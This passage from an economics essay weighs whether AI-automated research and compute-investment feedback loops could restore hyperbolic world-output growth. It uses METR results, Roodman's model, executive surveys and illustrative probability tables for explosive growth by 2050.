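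Direct tests of AI models as researchers suggest more modest gains. METR studied a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 82 successive improvements, training had become 33 times faster. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement. Six AI models, given an already highly optimized version and budgets of up to $10,000, made only small contributions. This fits the argument of *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest.

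Even if a feedback loop in AI research becomes self-sustaining, it might not stay that way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one used for epidemics. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, so rising difficulty can push it back below the critical level. The population feedback also stopped working after millennia, though for a different reason. Burtsev also shows that more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, so fast AI progress alone is not evidence of a loop.

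Other researchers are looking for signs that we could observe before full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives conditions for an explosion from how fast AI takes over research tasks, whereas most earlier models assume that AI already does all of them.

### From AI research to world output

Faster AI research would speed up GWP growth only if better AI also raised output across the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help with everything else. AI could become much better at tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, while improving slowly at the rest. GWP might then hardly change while AI research accelerated.

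The loop that most resembles the old population feedback is economic. Better AI raises output, some of the extra output pays for computing power, and more computing power both improves AI and supplies more AI workers. Davidson and three co-authors published a general theory of such loops in 2026. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, the economic loop and the research loop can together sustain an acceleration when neither would alone.

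The supply of potential AI workers is growing. By one estimate, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the human population grows 0.83%. In the old feedback, larger harvests directly fed more people, but extra output doesn't yet pay for most of the growth in AI computing. AI companies rely mainly on outside investors, who are betting on future revenue. If the extra output doesn't arrive, the spending will eventually have to slow.

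AI has had little effect on output so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. Even if every firm in the world gained that much, growth would rise by less than 0.3 percentage points a year, less than the gap between the IMF's growth figures for 2025 (3.5%) and 2026 (3.1%). There is therefore no sign yet in world growth that AI has restored the feedback.

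### Why a small weight on the hyperbolic model matters

Someone who finds the noise explanation unlikely may still want to consider it. In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman pointed out that giving his hyperbolic model even a tiny weight alongside a conventional forecast makes the average forecast of future output infinite, because output becomes infinite in some of the model's simulated paths.

If the conventional forecast is 3% growth, give or take 0.7 points, from 2025 to 2050, GWP rises from about $88 trillion to a median of $183 trillion. Giving the fitted hyperbolic model a weight of 5% raises the median only to about $185 trillion, but it raises the chance that GWP exceeds $500 trillion from practically zero to about 4%. About half of the hyperbolic paths reach infinity by 2050, so the average becomes infinite.

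The infinite average is a poor guide, because even a one-in-a-billion weight on the model would produce it. It also depends on taking the blow-up literally, which Roodman doesn't do. The size of the weight matters if output has a limit. With a limit of $10,000 trillion, a 5% weight would more than double the average forecast, but a 0.1% weight would add only a few trillion dollars. Roodman is still right that a small weight on the model can account for most of the chance of extreme outcomes while hardly changing the typical one.

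The next table applies this to the chance that GWP growth reaches 30% a year by 2050. All the inputs are illustrative:

- **The slowdown is noise:** about 70%. This is roughly the share of outcomes that reach 30% growth when the fitted model restarts from 2025, allowing for uncertainty in its parameters.
- **The feedback has lapsed:** 15% for someone cautious about AI, who sees a 30% chance that AI restores the feedback by 2040 and a 50% chance that explosive growth follows by 2050. Someone confident about AI, who puts the chance of restoring it at 80%, gets 40%.
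- **The model is wrong:** a third of the figure for a lapsed feedback, because history then gives no evidence that such a loop speeds up growth.

| Weight on noise | Weight on a wrong model | Weight on a lapsed feedback | Chance of explosive growth by 2050, cautious about AI | Same, confident about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 60% | 11% | 29% |
| 5% | 35% | 60% | 14% | 32% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 18% | 35% |
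| 20% | 20% | 60% | 24% | 41% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 30% | 41% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 40% | 48% |

A weight of about 10% on the slowdown being noise seems reasonable. The growth record since 2019 was about eight times as probable under steady growth as under the fitted model, so someone who thought the two equally likely in 2019 should now give the fitted model about 11%. Raising the weight on noise from 0% to 10% adds 6 or 7 percentage points to the probability of explosive growth. At the same weights, moving from the cautious to the confident view of AI adds about 18, so most of the disagreement about explosive growth at a 10% weight is about AI.

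The experts that Cunningham and colleagues cite give very different forecasts about AI. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. The METR and Clark forecasts are about different events, and neither event would guarantee faster GWP growth.

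### What 1/g should do by 2035

The reciprocal of the GWP growth rate was about 29 years in 2025, and the IMF's forecast for 2026 implies 32. The explanations of the slowdown differ over where it should go next:

| Explanation | GWP growth in 2035 | 1/g in 2035, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, and growth returns to the fitted curve | about 14% | 7 |
| Hyperbolic growth continues from the 3.5% of the 2010s | about 5% | 20 |
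| The model is wrong, and growth stays steady | about 3% | 33 |
| The feedback has lapsed, and AI doesn't restore it | a little under 3% | about 35 and rising |
| The feedback has lapsed, and AI restores it | rising | falling, at a pace that history can't supply |

Another decade of 3% growth would have a probability of only about 8% under the fitted model, so it would leave very little support for the noise explanation. But it wouldn't show whether the model is wrong or the feedback has lapsed, because the difference between 33 and 35 years is smaller than ordinary variation in growth. Telling those two apart would take a longer record of frontier growth.

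An AI-driven acceleration would also show up late in GWP. Christiano describes a scenario in which an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two. If that part grows by 50% a year, it adds only half a percentage point to world growth while it is 1% of the economy, which would be hard to notice. Once it is 10% of the economy, it adds 5 points, and 1/g drops from about 30 years to about 12. Growing from 1% to 10% would take roughly three to seven years, and for most of that time 1/g would be about what it has been since the 1970s.
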